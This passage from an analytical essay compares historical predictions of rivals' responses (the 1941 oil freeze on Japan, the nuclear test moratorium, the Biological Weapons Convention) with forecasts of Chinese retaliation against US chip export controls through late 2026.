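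According to an online essay by Vandenbroeck, the Japanese government also offered in August to barter $60 million of silk for American goods of the same value, mainly oil. Acheson and Vice President Henry Wallace rejected the offer in mid-September. Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on December 7.

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt wanted a total embargo. According to Friar Musings, he and Hull deliberately left the freeze ambiguous to keep some room for manoeuvre. Acheson's strictness removed that room, and neither Roosevelt nor Hull overruled him. Vandenbroeck argues that the severity was planned. Officials had watched Japan hurry to withdraw its dollars in the first half of 1941, had come to see a dollar freeze as deadlier than an embargo on particular goods, and had drafted the order in March. Both are popular accounts, and both may be partly right. The March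 draft shows that somebody was planning a severe measure, but not that Roosevelt meant to stop the oil. He did not restore the flow, which suggests that he accepted the result, whatever he had first intended.

Roosevelt's intention mattered less for predicting Japan's response than what the committee did. JACAR's commentary states that the United States prohibited all oil exports and does not mention the licences that Japan might in theory have obtained. The officials who feared war had made a good prediction about a complete freeze, which Roosevelt was not supposed to be adopting. Japan was already moving south, so nobody can say whether it would have fought anyway, but Acheson's assurance that a complete freeze would be safe was badly wrong.

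### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1963

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to start one. President Dwight Eisenhower was furious at the timing. He went ahead with the American tests and added more, then announced in August that the United States would stop too. After a final round of tests on both sides, the moratorium took effect on November 3. There were no inspections, but the three governments began talks in Geneva on a permanent ban.

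American officials disagreed about who would benefit from a nuclear test ban. Eisenhower's science adviser thought it would preserve the American lead, while the Pentagon thought it would hurt the United States militarily. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study of nuclear cooperation between rivals, finds it puzzling that the Soviet Union proposed a ban while it was behind. American intelligence analysts at the time thought that Moscow expected its main gains to be political. A ban would make nuclear weapons look more repugnant than other weapons, which could divide NATO and make it harder for the West to threaten to use them.

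#### A mistake about detection

The Geneva talks soon stalled over inspections. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (the force of 5,000 tons of TNT). American data from tests that autumn suggested the limit was nearer 20 kilotons. If so, cheating would be much easier than the experts had thought. The United States asked for more inspections, and the Soviet Union resisted.

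Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, report that the revision was wrong. The US Air Force had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and therefore how many natural tremors could be mistaken for a bomb. The work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. Soviet negotiators had rightly disputed the numbers, though perhaps not because they had checked them. McDonnell says that Soviet scientists had instructions to ignore or reject any evidence that favoured intrusive inspections, so the Americans had little chance of telling a correct objection from an excuse.

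#### What American analysts predicted

The Office of the Historian has published several of the secret estimates that American intelligence agencies wrote in these years. The most useful are *Probable Soviet Position on Nuclear Weapons Testing* (after July 1959), *Probable Short-Term Reactions to U.S. Resumption of Nuclear Tests* (January 1961), and *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961, the week after the moratorium ended). McDonnell quotes another, from April 1961.

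| When | What the analysts predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| After July 1959 | For the time being, the Soviet Union would not test unless the United States did so first | True for about two years; then the Soviet Union tested first |
| After July 1959 | It was highly unlikely to accept a limited ban with international controls, and more likely to accept one without them | In 1963 it signed a limited ban without international inspectors |
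| January 1961 | If the United States resumed testing, the Soviet Union would eventually follow | The United States did not go first |
| April 1961 | The Soviet Union had probably not tested in secret, because exposure would damage it politically | Four months later it announced openly that it would test |
| September 1961 | The Soviet Union would probably soon explode a very large bomb | It exploded the largest ever, of 50 megatons, on October 30 |

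The 1959 estimate's main prediction, that the Soviets would not be the first to resume testing, proved wrong, but its other judgments were more accurate. The analysts warned that Soviet willingness to go without tests might fade if a considerable time passed without a treaty. They also expected that if Moscow signed a ban and later abandoned it, it would use some pretext, such as accusing a Western power of breaking the agreement. In August 1961, the Soviet government justified its decision to resume testing by claiming that the Americans were about to start testing underground. The analysts therefore had a good idea of how the restraint might end, but not when.

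In the January 1961 estimate, agencies can be seen predicting what suited them. The director for intelligence of the Joint Staff, which served the heads of the armed forces, rejected the whole document. He thought there was a good case that American tests would pressure the Soviet Union into accepting American terms for inspection. The Pentagon had pressed for a return to testing throughout the moratorium, so his view may have been wishful thinking or advocacy, and his prediction was never tested. But he was right to complain that the other analysts had not considered the possibility at all.

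#### What Khrushchev was deciding

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had publicly vowed for months not to be the first to resume nuclear testing, as Time's *Russia* reported at the time. But *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), drawing on Russian memoirs, describes a private Kremlin meeting on July 10, 1961, at which he told his nuclear scientists that testing would resume that autumn. When the physicist Andrei Sakharov argued that more tests were unnecessary, Khrushchev snapped at him not to tell politicians what to do.

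American analysts, writing in September, dated the decision to late July. They thought Khrushchev made it after a military air show, a halt to troop cuts and a larger defence budget had all failed to soften the West over the disputed, divided city of Berlin. If he had already made up his mind by July 10, those measures had much less time to fail. The analysts were probably right that Berlin mattered, but they seem to have worked out the neat sequence afterwards.

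Khrushchev's motive for resuming nuclear tests is still disputed. In his memoirs he blamed pressure from scientists and the military, and Burr and Montford also describe military pressure. Wellerstein accepts that he felt this pressure but puts more weight on Berlin and on his wish to look tough to President John F. Kennedy, whom he thought weak. A Russian account from PRoAtom presents the resumption as an attempt to speed up disarmament talks, which is hard to reconcile with his threats over Berlin in the same months. Sakharov's objection counts against the idea that the scientists as a group pushed Khrushchev to resume.

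Each government seems to have hoped the other would resume nuclear testing first. After a hostile summit in Vienna in June 1961, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the question was how to leave the test-ban talks so that the Soviets would seem responsible. According to the September estimate, Soviet leaders had probably expected the Americans to resume testing that spring and take the blame. Both were right that the other wanted to resume. By July or August, it appeared to the Soviets that Kennedy had still not decided to resume early, and Khrushchev stopped waiting for the Americans to go first.

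The Americans spent most of the moratorium worrying about secret Soviet tests. During it, Eisenhower approved some nuclear experiments of his own, each releasing less energy than a pound of TNT. Khrushchev then resumed testing openly, which inspectors could not have prevented. The Soviet Union announced the decision in a radio broadcast on August 30 and exploded a bomb two days later. An *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian records that Washington learned of the announcement in advance through intelligence channels and was drafting its reply before the news was public.

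The analysts' more basic mistake was to assume that Khrushchev still cared about world opinion as much as he had in 1958. They based their predictions that he would not test largely on the political damage it would do, but by the summer of 1961 he apparently thought he would gain more by frightening people than by reassuring them. The September estimate describes this change well but came a week too late to serve as a forecast.

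#### The treaty of 1963

In April 1959, Eisenhower suggested banning only atmospheric nuclear tests, and Khrushchev called the idea deceptive. Khrushchev kept refusing any similar ban until the late spring of 1963. By then, the Cuban Missile Crisis had made both governments more interested in an agreement, and his quarrel with China had got worse.

The two sides also came fairly close to a complete test ban. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in December 1962 and said he would allow two or three a year. The Americans had started from 20, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left both sides free to test underground.

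Khrushchev explained in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. His incentive resembled the one Fearon described, except that he had weakness to hide rather than strength. Without knowing this, an American could reasonably have taken his refusal of inspections as a sign that he planned to cheat, but may have been wrong about the reason.

### The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972

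In November 1969 the United States announced that it would end its offensive biological weapons programme, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and it destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain had given up its own programme and proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then worked out the final text with the United States. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) notes that the two governments removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site inspection from the British draft. The remaining text banned developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons, and the Soviet Union signed it in April 1972.

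The American prediction has to be inferred from the treaty. A government that signs a ban without inspections assumes either that the other side will comply or that a breach would do its own side little harm. The treaty had none of the monitoring that deters cheating in Gan's model of a pause.

At the end of 1971, months before the signing, the Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Between 40 and 50 facilities eventually took part, and seven or eight of the plants could together have started making thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order. *Biohazard*, Alibek's memoir from inside the programme, describes stockpiles of hundreds of tons of anthrax near Russian cities. Western governments got a detailed inside account only in October 1989, nearly 18 years after the expansion began, when the director of a major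 Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. Over the next two years, American and British leaders and officials raised the matter as many as 15 times. Mikhail Gorbachev denied the programme existed, although Politburo documents show he knew about it.

#### What Soviet officials believed about the Americans

Soviet officials predicted that the Americans would cheat, and part of the American government had encouraged them to think so. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After the United States announced in November 1969 that it was giving up a whole class of weapons, they used a double agent to pass on the claim that a secret American weapons programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. Giving up the weapons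 should have reassured the Soviet Union, but the deception gave Soviet officials reason to distrust the announcement.

How much harm the deception did is uncertain, and the leading scholars of the subject have assessed it differently at different times. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a 2012 book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who called the deception a horrendous mistake and thought it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never stopped. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports the book's claim that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing so. But in 2014, after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception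 did not affect the decision to violate the treaty.

These views are compatible if the false belief affected how much the Soviet Union produced but not whether it cheated. Leitenberg also found no mention of the deception in the Central Committee documents, but that is weak evidence about 1971 because the documents date from 1986 to 1992.

The belief lasted a long time on very little evidence. Soviet intelligence agencies apparently never identified a possible site for such a programme in the United States. Mirror imaging may have helped sustain the belief, since people who were secretly breaking a treaty would have found it easy to imagine the Americans doing the same.

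### Why one prediction did better

Japan's response was easier to predict in 1921 than in 1941, because in 1921 its government had settled on a minimum ratio, had put it in writing, and would have to act on it within months. Good access doesn't explain why the earlier prediction succeeded, since the Americans could read Tokyo's diplomatic cables in both years. In July 1941, Washington could not have learned from the cables whether Japan would go to war if its oil stopped, because Japan's leaders had not yet decided and the embargo itself would influence their decision.

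The forecasts also had to stay true for very different lengths of time. Hughes needed Japan's minimum to hold until the delegates signed. The 1959 analysts described a policy that Khrushchev could drop whenever his circumstances changed, and he dropped it two years later. Signing the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections meant relying on Soviet conduct indefinitely.

It also mattered whether a breach could be detected. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so the Americans mostly needed to predict whether Japan would sign. With biological weapons, the Soviet signature was almost no evidence of what Soviet laboratories would do. McDonnell concludes from his own cases that cooperation between nuclear rivals lasts longer when cheating is hard to conceal, neither side expects to gain on the other, and both are thinking years ahead. As the moratorium showed, these conditions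 can change while an agreement is in effect.

Two of the predictions were about responses to something that didn't happen. If The Globalist is right, Roosevelt planned a freeze with oil licences, but Japan responded to a freeze without them. The January 1961 estimate concerned what the Soviet Union would do after an American test. A forecaster can avoid the first error by asking who will administer a measure and what those people want.

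The influence of hope is harder to assess. Acheson wanted a complete freeze and thought it would be safe. The Joint Staff's intelligence director worked for people who wanted to test, and he thought testing might change the Soviets' minds. But Hughes wanted the 5-5-3 ratio just as much, and he was right. His evidence did not depend on his hopes, since the cables could as easily have shown that Japan would walk out.

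### Why four cases can't give a rate

One of these four predictions was correct, but four cases are too few to show how often governments predict their rivals correctly. Even if the cases had been drawn at random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 percent to about 81 percent. They were not drawn at random, and all four are American predictions about Japan or the Soviet Union.

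The four cases are famous, mostly because something went wrong. Historians have studied the road to Pearl Harbor far more closely than they have studied restrictions that a rival complained about and then accepted. A case qualifies only if it is well documented on both sides, and states open their records selectively. Russia's three main military biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

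McDonnell explains how he chose his cases. He listed the significant occasions on which the United States had tried to cooperate with a great-power rival on nuclear security, then chose one success, one failure and one agreement that began well and later collapsed, partly because all three were well documented. That mix was useful for finding out what makes cooperation succeed, but it doesn't show how often cooperation succeeds, because the share of successes in his study would have been the same even if nearly every attempt had failed.

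Even the count of one in four depends on what counts as a prediction. The moratorium alone produced at least five, ranging from a correct guess about a limited ban to a forecast that wrongly expected an American test to come first. The same 1959 document could be used to argue that intelligence analysts are good or bad at such predictions, depending on whether one cites its warning that Soviet restraint might fade or its assumption about what Moscow would do in the meantime.

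These cases show that a state can sign a ban while expanding the banned programme, and that a committee can turn a partial restriction into a total one. They are weaker evidence of how often such things happen. To estimate how often a rival gives way, researchers have to choose the cases before they look at the outcomes, as they have tried to do with large collections of economic sanctions.

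## Predicted and actual Chinese responses to chip export controls

Since October 2022, analysts have published predictions of how China would respond to each new American chip control, and enough time has passed to compare a useful number of them with what China did. The historical cases mostly lack forecasts like these, published before the outcome was known.

### The belief in escalation dominance

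In the summer of 2023, Allen, a former Pentagon official who ran a technology programme at CSIS, wrote in Time that the Biden administration believed it had "escalation dominance" over China, meaning that China could hurt the United States only by hurting itself more. China couldn't make the best chips or the machines that produce them, and could get them only from the United States and its allies. China's main leverage was its minerals, which other countries could also mine and refine if their governments paid for it.

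No official seems to have published this as a forecast. When reporters asked the Commerce Department about retaliation in December 2022, a spokesperson refused to speculate. Allen's account is therefore second-hand, and he supported the controls.

Analysts outside government did make predictions. For S&P Global, Moors and DiMolfetta (2022) collected several about rare earths, metals used in magnets for electric cars and weapons. Jeff McElroy, an S&P analyst, thought it "extremely unlikely" that China would weaponise them against the United States specifically. Chris Miller, who studies the chip industry, said most kinds of retaliation would shrink China's role in the world economy. Ross Embleton of the research firm Wood Mackenzie pointed out that the Americans were paying customers. Four months later Feng (2023), a master's student in international studies, wrote that Beijing could do little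 to retaliate without devastating consequences.

Others took the danger more seriously. Yu Miaojie, an adviser to China's commerce ministry, said in October 2022 that China could restrict or tax its rare-earth exports, but American observers dismissed the idea. Jeff Moon, a former American trade official, wrote in The Hill's *China's retaliation playbook can't meet the US export control challenge* that rare earths were the obvious candidate if China chose to withhold something foreign firms needed. An analyst quoted in Egypt Independent that autumn thought they might be China's most valuable source of leverage.

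### A slow reply

Moon also told the South China Morning Post that "China retaliates fully plus 10 per cent." At first, Beijing did far less. It condemned the controls and, in December 2022, complained to the World Trade Organization. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* suggested that the Communist Party congress in October 2022 might explain the muted response, and added that Beijing had few options in the near term. People who believed in escalation dominance could take the limited response as confirmation.

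China's retaliation became visible in 2023. That spring, Allen's CSIS paper *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* reported that Chinese antitrust officials were slowing or blocking nearly every merger involving an American chip company. China had also opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. Allen thought Micron would probably lose the Chinese memory market, which was worth $3.3 billion a year to the company. In late May, more than seven months after the controls, Chinese regulators barred Micron's chips from critical infrastructure, a narrower ban than Allen had expected. That summer, China also began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium.

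These moves fit a pattern Moon had described in The Hill, in which China tries to inflict proportionate pain when it retaliates, avoid harm to itself and keep some deniability. The regulators cited cybersecurity for the Micron ban, while Chinese diplomats privately admitted that it was political. Moon's list of possible tactics, which ran from boycotts and legal harassment to armed conflict, was less useful as a forecast because almost any response would have matched something on it.

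Up to this point, the assumption of escalation dominance looked sound. Chip companies expected no material harm from China's export licences for gallium and germanium, and Allen read the licences as a warning shot. CSIS judged that China had so far concluded that restricting rare earths would do it more harm than good.

### Why the price of rare earths misled people

McElroy's forecast had held for more than two years when China imposed controls on seven rare earths in April 2025. On a generous reading, it could be said to hold even then, because China was responding to President Trump's tariffs rather than to a chip control. That argument no longer applied in October 2025, when China widened the controls ten days after a new American export rule.

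The forecasts' reasoning was more seriously flawed than their timing. American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals were worth about $160 million in 2021, whereas China spent more than $350 billion on imported chips in 2020. China would lose little revenue by ending rare-earth sales to the United States, but a missing magnet can stop a production line however little it costs. The small value of the trade was therefore a reason to expect China to restrict those exports.

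Replacing the Chinese supply also took too long for the argument to hold. Allen had called this a question of political will, though he acknowledged that it would take some time. Trump had the will, and Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026) reports five executive orders on minerals in four months, but it also notes that mines and processing plants take years to build. In May 2026 China's rare-earth exports were still about half their level before the restrictions. Jack Lifton, who heads an organisation for critical-minerals companies that would profit from a drive to build mines, had correctly warned Moors and DiMolfetta in 2022 that America and Europe were "totally incapable of self-sufficiency".

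The claim of escalation dominance may still prove true over ten years. But in 2025 the shortage began long before replacements could be available, and the US president had to decide how to respond in the meantime.

The forecasters could have known that Beijing was preparing to retaliate. In April 2020 Xi Jinping said that China should make foreign supply chains more dependent on it, to deter others from cutting off its supplies. China passed an export control law the same year. In a report for the Dutch foreign ministry, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues describe a system that China built over a decade, mainly to deter and coerce rivals in economic conflict. Miller and Embleton weighed the loss of customers and of a reputation for reliability, much as a company would, but according to CSIS, China's leaders had treated chips mainly as a matter of national security since 2018. If so, the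 forecasts went wrong more because they assumed China would reason as the forecasters did than because of wishful thinking.

### What each side expected in the autumn of 2025

Beijing also made forecasts about Washington. Cui Fan, a trade professor who advises China's commerce ministry, described them in a post that Geopolitechs translated as *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. At talks in London in June 2025, China agreed to process rare-earth licences and the United States agreed to lift a series of restrictions. Washington had always refused to bargain over export controls, and Cui thinks this was probably the first time it gave any ground on them. In July, Nvidia said it would soon be able to sell the H20, a chip it had weakened for the Chinese market, which the Trump administration had blocked in April.

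Cui's impression is that Beijing hoped at this stage for a general easing of the controls but lost that hope during July and August. Members of Congress objected to the H20 sales, and some backed a bill that, by Cui's account, would make exported chips trackable and allow them to be shut down remotely. Congressman John Moolenaar proposed letting China buy only chips slightly better than its own, to keep its total computing power below a tenth of America's. Cui defends Beijing's conduct throughout, and he presents his impression as an observation rather than inside knowledge. But Chinese officials did start to worry more openly about the security of American chips in those months.

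On September 29 the Commerce Department issued the affiliates rule, which extended American restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. By Cui's count, this raised the number of restricted Chinese companies from just over 1,100 to many thousands. China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures".

On October 9, China announced export controls on rare earths that reached far beyond its borders. A foreign product could need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of its value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Much of the design came from US controls. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* points out that China adopted Washington's 50 percent ownership test and almost the same technical thresholds for chips.

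American officials said the move had come "out of the blue" and accused China of escalating. Cui replied that their surprise was surprising, since the United States had introduced about 20 restrictive measures since talks in Madrid in mid-September. The American officials were comparing their one ownership rule with a Chinese licence requirement that could affect manufacturers worldwide, while Cui was comparing China's package with everything the United States had done that month and with similar American rules dating back to 1959.

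Beijing had responded within a day to an American blacklisting on September 12, and within nine days to another on September 16. A response to the affiliates rule by early October was therefore quite predictable. Its size was much harder to predict, because the September responses had been an investigation into American chip imports and penalties on six American organisations.

Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. He and Xi then agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. According to the White House, China would suspend the October controls, issue general licences for several minerals and drop its investigations into American chip companies (Hindustan Times, *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes*, 2025). The United States abandoned the threatened tariff and halved another. It also suspended the affiliates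 rule from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

Beijing's retaliation led Washington to reverse a six-week-old rule but left the main chip controls, then three years old, in place. This is strong evidence against the idea that China could only lose by escalating, but weaker evidence that China could force Washington to give up the controls it values most.

In October 2023, Rhodium Group's *All In* identified another American assumption: that diplomacy could keep a growing cycle of retaliation under control. Diplomacy did not prevent the escalation of 2025, but it interrupted it within a month. By then Trump was president and his own tariffs had started much of the conflict, so the episode was a poor test of what Biden's officials had assumed.

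### Turning down Nvidia's chips

After Busan, the United States offered China better chips than before, and China declined them. Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, and the licensing rule followed in January. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) extended the same treatment to similar chips from other makers. Nvidia would pay the US government a quarter of the revenue from its H200 sales there. According to Tech Times, the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers by mid-May, but no chips had reached them. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) reported that the Chinese government still had not approved imports as of June.

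If China is short of chips but refuses foreign ones, it may be bluffing. Alternatively, it may have decided to buy domestic chips, or it may distrust the seller or not want the chips much. Each explanation leads to different expectations about what else China would do.

Chinese companies want American chips, so the reluctance to buy them came from the government. ByteDance and Alibaba train models on them in other countries' data centres. Chinese developers still say that they prefer Nvidia's products and that domestic chipmakers can't meet demand, according to the consultant Paul Triolo, cited in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026). Bresnick cites a report that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which would provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce.

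If Beijing is refusing the H200 as a bargaining tactic, to get a more advanced chip or wider relief, it should keep raising the subject and accept once the terms improve. Chinese accounts of the September 2026 summit in Washington did not mention export controls, which seems to count against this. But The Korea Times reported that the American side had already taken security-related controls off the table, so Xi may have seen no point in asking. A better test may come if the United States offers China its more advanced Blackwell chips, which Trump said in November 2026 might happen in two or three years, according to CNA. If Beijing refused those too, even when offered without a revenue charge or other awkward conditions, the bargaining explanation would be hard to maintain.

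A policy of self-reliance should produce a more selective refusal, with officials blocking American chips only where Chinese ones are good enough. Bresnick describes something close to this. Officials reportedly told AI laboratories to use domestic chips for running finished models, while considering the H200 for advanced research, and told data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers. Local governments also offer financial incentives. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, describes a development zone in Beijing that refunds 40 percent of a company's computing costs if it uses domestic chips and 30 percent if it doesn't.

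Chinese officials may fear that American chips contain tracking or shutdown features, and the bill in Congress would have given them reason to. But companies that rent chips abroad are at least as exposed to an American cutoff, and they kept renting. Fear of losing the supply is a more plausible form of distrust. In practice it is hard to distinguish from a policy of self-reliance, because it is the main reason for such a policy. An offer of guaranteed supply over several years would help distinguish them, because a rise in orders would mean that fear of a cutoff had been holding orders back.

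On this evidence, the best explanation for Beijing's refusal of H200 imports is that it wants self-reliance because it distrusts American supply. The refusal doesn't look like a simple bluff, since by September 2026 it had lasted most of a year despite some harm to Chinese developers. The harm was smaller than it appeared, though, because they could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia or elsewhere. The American rule of November 2026 makes renting harder. If Beijing now starts to approve H200 imports, its earlier refusal probably depended on developers having the rented chips. Approvals wouldn't prove that it had been bluffing, because a selective import policy would also let in more foreign chips during a shortage.

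### Whether the controls caused the self-reliance drive

Nvidia has complained that the controls spurred China to develop its own chips, which implies that China would have done less to develop them without the controls. Moon called this common objection a "red herring" in 2022, because Beijing had wanted technological independence for years.

CSIS assembled strong evidence for Moon's side. A 2015 Chinese government plan already aimed to replace imported chips. In April 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that had broken sanctions on Iran, and nearly bankrupted it. Within three months a ministry newspaper began a series on 35 technologies that foreigners could withhold, seven of them in chipmaking. China put another $35 billion into its national chip fund in 2019, and a 2020 policy treated imports of foreign chipmaking equipment as temporary. One American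 official told CSIS that on a scale of one to ten, China's effort to remove foreign technology was "already an eleven" before October 2022.

But the action against ZTE was itself an American export control. The evidence shows that the October 2022 controls did not start China's drive for chip independence, but suggests that this earlier control made it urgent. CSIS says that before the ZTE action, chip independence was one desirable economic goal among many.

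The 2022 controls also gave Chinese suppliers customers they had struggled to win. Chinese chip factories had preferred foreign machines because they worked better, so domestic toolmakers got little of the practice they needed to improve. After the controls, a commentator in ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls* urged factories to avoid America's "honey trap" and make supporting Chinese suppliers their top goal. An American chip executive told CSIS that Washington's actions were frightening enough to drive Chinese firms away from American products without any order from Beijing. Sun quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who testified to Congress in April 2026 that the controls had prompted an accelerated, whole-of-nation effort. Douglas Fuller's chapter in Qiao-Franco and colleagues describes Huawei organising a supply chain to withstand sanctions, which may leave China with a more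 capable chip industry than the controls' designers intended.

Chinese suppliers' share of the domestic AI server market rose while Washington was banning exports of Nvidia's best products and Beijing was keeping out some of the permitted ones, so sales figures can't show how much of the rise the US controls caused. The controls also deprive Chinese makers of chipmaking tools of foreign parts and advice, so Chinese firms may have gained customers while losing quality.

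Bresnick and Sun disagree about what further controls would do. Bresnick expects them to add little to China's ambitions, because Beijing already assumes that Washington could cut it off at any time. Sun argues that each new control pushes companies towards subsidised domestic computing, which ties them more closely to the state. He concedes that this would stop working if Chinese chips became too poor to train competitive models. Both could be right, since Bresnick mainly describes the government's aims while Sun describes companies' incentives. If so, a new American control would change Beijing's plans very little but increase orders for Chinese chips.

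Each explanation for China's drive to make its own chips also serves someone's interests. If the controls caused the drive, Nvidia has a case for resuming sales to China. If China was committed to it regardless, the officials who wrote the controls are not to blame for China's progress. Some of the evidence for that commitment comes from CSIS's interviews with American officials.

### The rule of November 2026

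For a year after Busan, according to The Business Times, the two governments kept a tacit bargain in which Chinese minerals would flow and Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions. Fear of retaliation seems to have restrained American officials. In November 2026, Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on one of Nvidia's customers to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

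On May 31, Washington issued guidance on chip sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which tested the limits of the bargain. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains that the guidance confirmed a requirement dating from 2023. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) shows that China's commerce ministry urged the United States to correct its practices but made no threats.

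The November 16 rule is much broader. It limits chip rentals by Chinese companies and requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Linked data centres count as one, so a company can't escape the limit by spreading its work among several sites. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that countries which tolerate evasion could face penalties. The rule still lets Chinese companies rent computing power inside the United States and use foreign data centres for systems that recommend content.

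The American government presented these measures as closing loopholes. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics wrote at the time that much would depend on whether Beijing accepted that description. Beijing did not accept it, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and complained that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

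Forecasts made that week differed. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong expected targeted measures that would preserve the truce. Analysts told CNA that Beijing was prepared to respond in kind to further restrictions. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said Beijing had good reason to protect its relationship with Trump and advised it not to bring back the rare-earth controls.

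Xi greeted Trump in Shenzhen on November 18. China's account of their talks promised cooperation on AI but did not mention chips. On November 24 the commerce ministry extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until January 27, 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that exporters still need licences and can't sell to the American military.

China's pause on new rare-earth controls lasts only until January 10. Beijing extended it on November 9, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and left the extension in place after the American rule came out a week later. The trade truce also expires on January 10, and the public can comment on the American rule until January 18. By the time the gallium suspension ends, Beijing will therefore know whether the truce has survived and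 what companies have said about the rule.

The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that people who follow Beijing closely disagree about why it held back. Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia shortly before the rule, amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive, and returned after Trump lobbied for him. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called this a huge victory for China. He thought Beijing had probably planned the extension already but might have announced it early as a message to Trump. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University denied that the extension was a reward. He said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and could escalate again if Washington went further.

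Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that different American agencies had "different practices" and that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. His expectation was more cautious than the hope Cui described in mid-2025. Zhou added that China's response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies. If he is right, retaliation should become more likely when American officials refuse licences or data centres cancel Chinese contracts, whatever happens to Huang.

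The threat may be a bluff, but a few weeks is too little time to tell. China took more than seven months to punish Micron after the 2022 controls and ten days to answer the affiliates rule. On December 1 the commerce ministry was still complaining about the restrictions on rented chips, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

On November 30, two weeks after the rule, China announced licence requirements for exports of advanced humanoid robots, which may have been a response to it. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) treated the requirements as an answer to American robot restrictions from July. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University saw them as part of a wider effort to control technologies in which Chinese firms are important. They could also be the targeted measure that Wong expected.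 China tends to keep its retaliation deniable, which makes forecasts like his very difficult to score.

### The forecasts side by side

| Prediction | Author | Date | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China could restrict or tax rare-earth exports | Yu, in Moors and DiMolfetta | October 2022 | It restricted them from April 2025 |
| China has no obvious reply; rare earths are its most effective option of withholding goods | Moon, in The Hill | Autumn 2022 | Limited retaliation in 2023, rare-earth controls in 2025 |
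| China is "extremely unlikely" to weaponise rare earths against the United States | McElroy, in Moors and DiMolfetta | December 2022 | Held for over two years, then failed |
| Beijing can do little to retaliate without devastating costs | Feng | April 2023 | It won concessions in 2025 |
| Micron will probably lose the Chinese memory market | CSIS | Spring 2023 | Partly right: a ban in critical infrastructure |
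| Diplomacy can manage a cycle of retaliation | Biden administration, according to Rhodium Group | October 2023 | Escalation in 2025, then a truce |
| China will take "all necessary measures" against the affiliates rule | Commerce ministry, in Geopolitechs | Autumn 2025 | Sweeping controls ten days after the rule |
| China will take targeted measures and keep the truce | Wong, in The Business Times | November 17, 2026 | Truce intact; no measure that Beijing has tied to the rule |
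| China will take countermeasures if Washington persists | Commerce ministry, in Global Times | November 17, 2026 | None that Beijing has tied to the rule |

Yu's successful prediction may not show much foresight. He said only that China could act, and Chinese diplomats made so many threats in those years that some were bound to come true. As an adviser to the ministry, he also had a reason to sound alarming, since his warning might have discouraged the next control.

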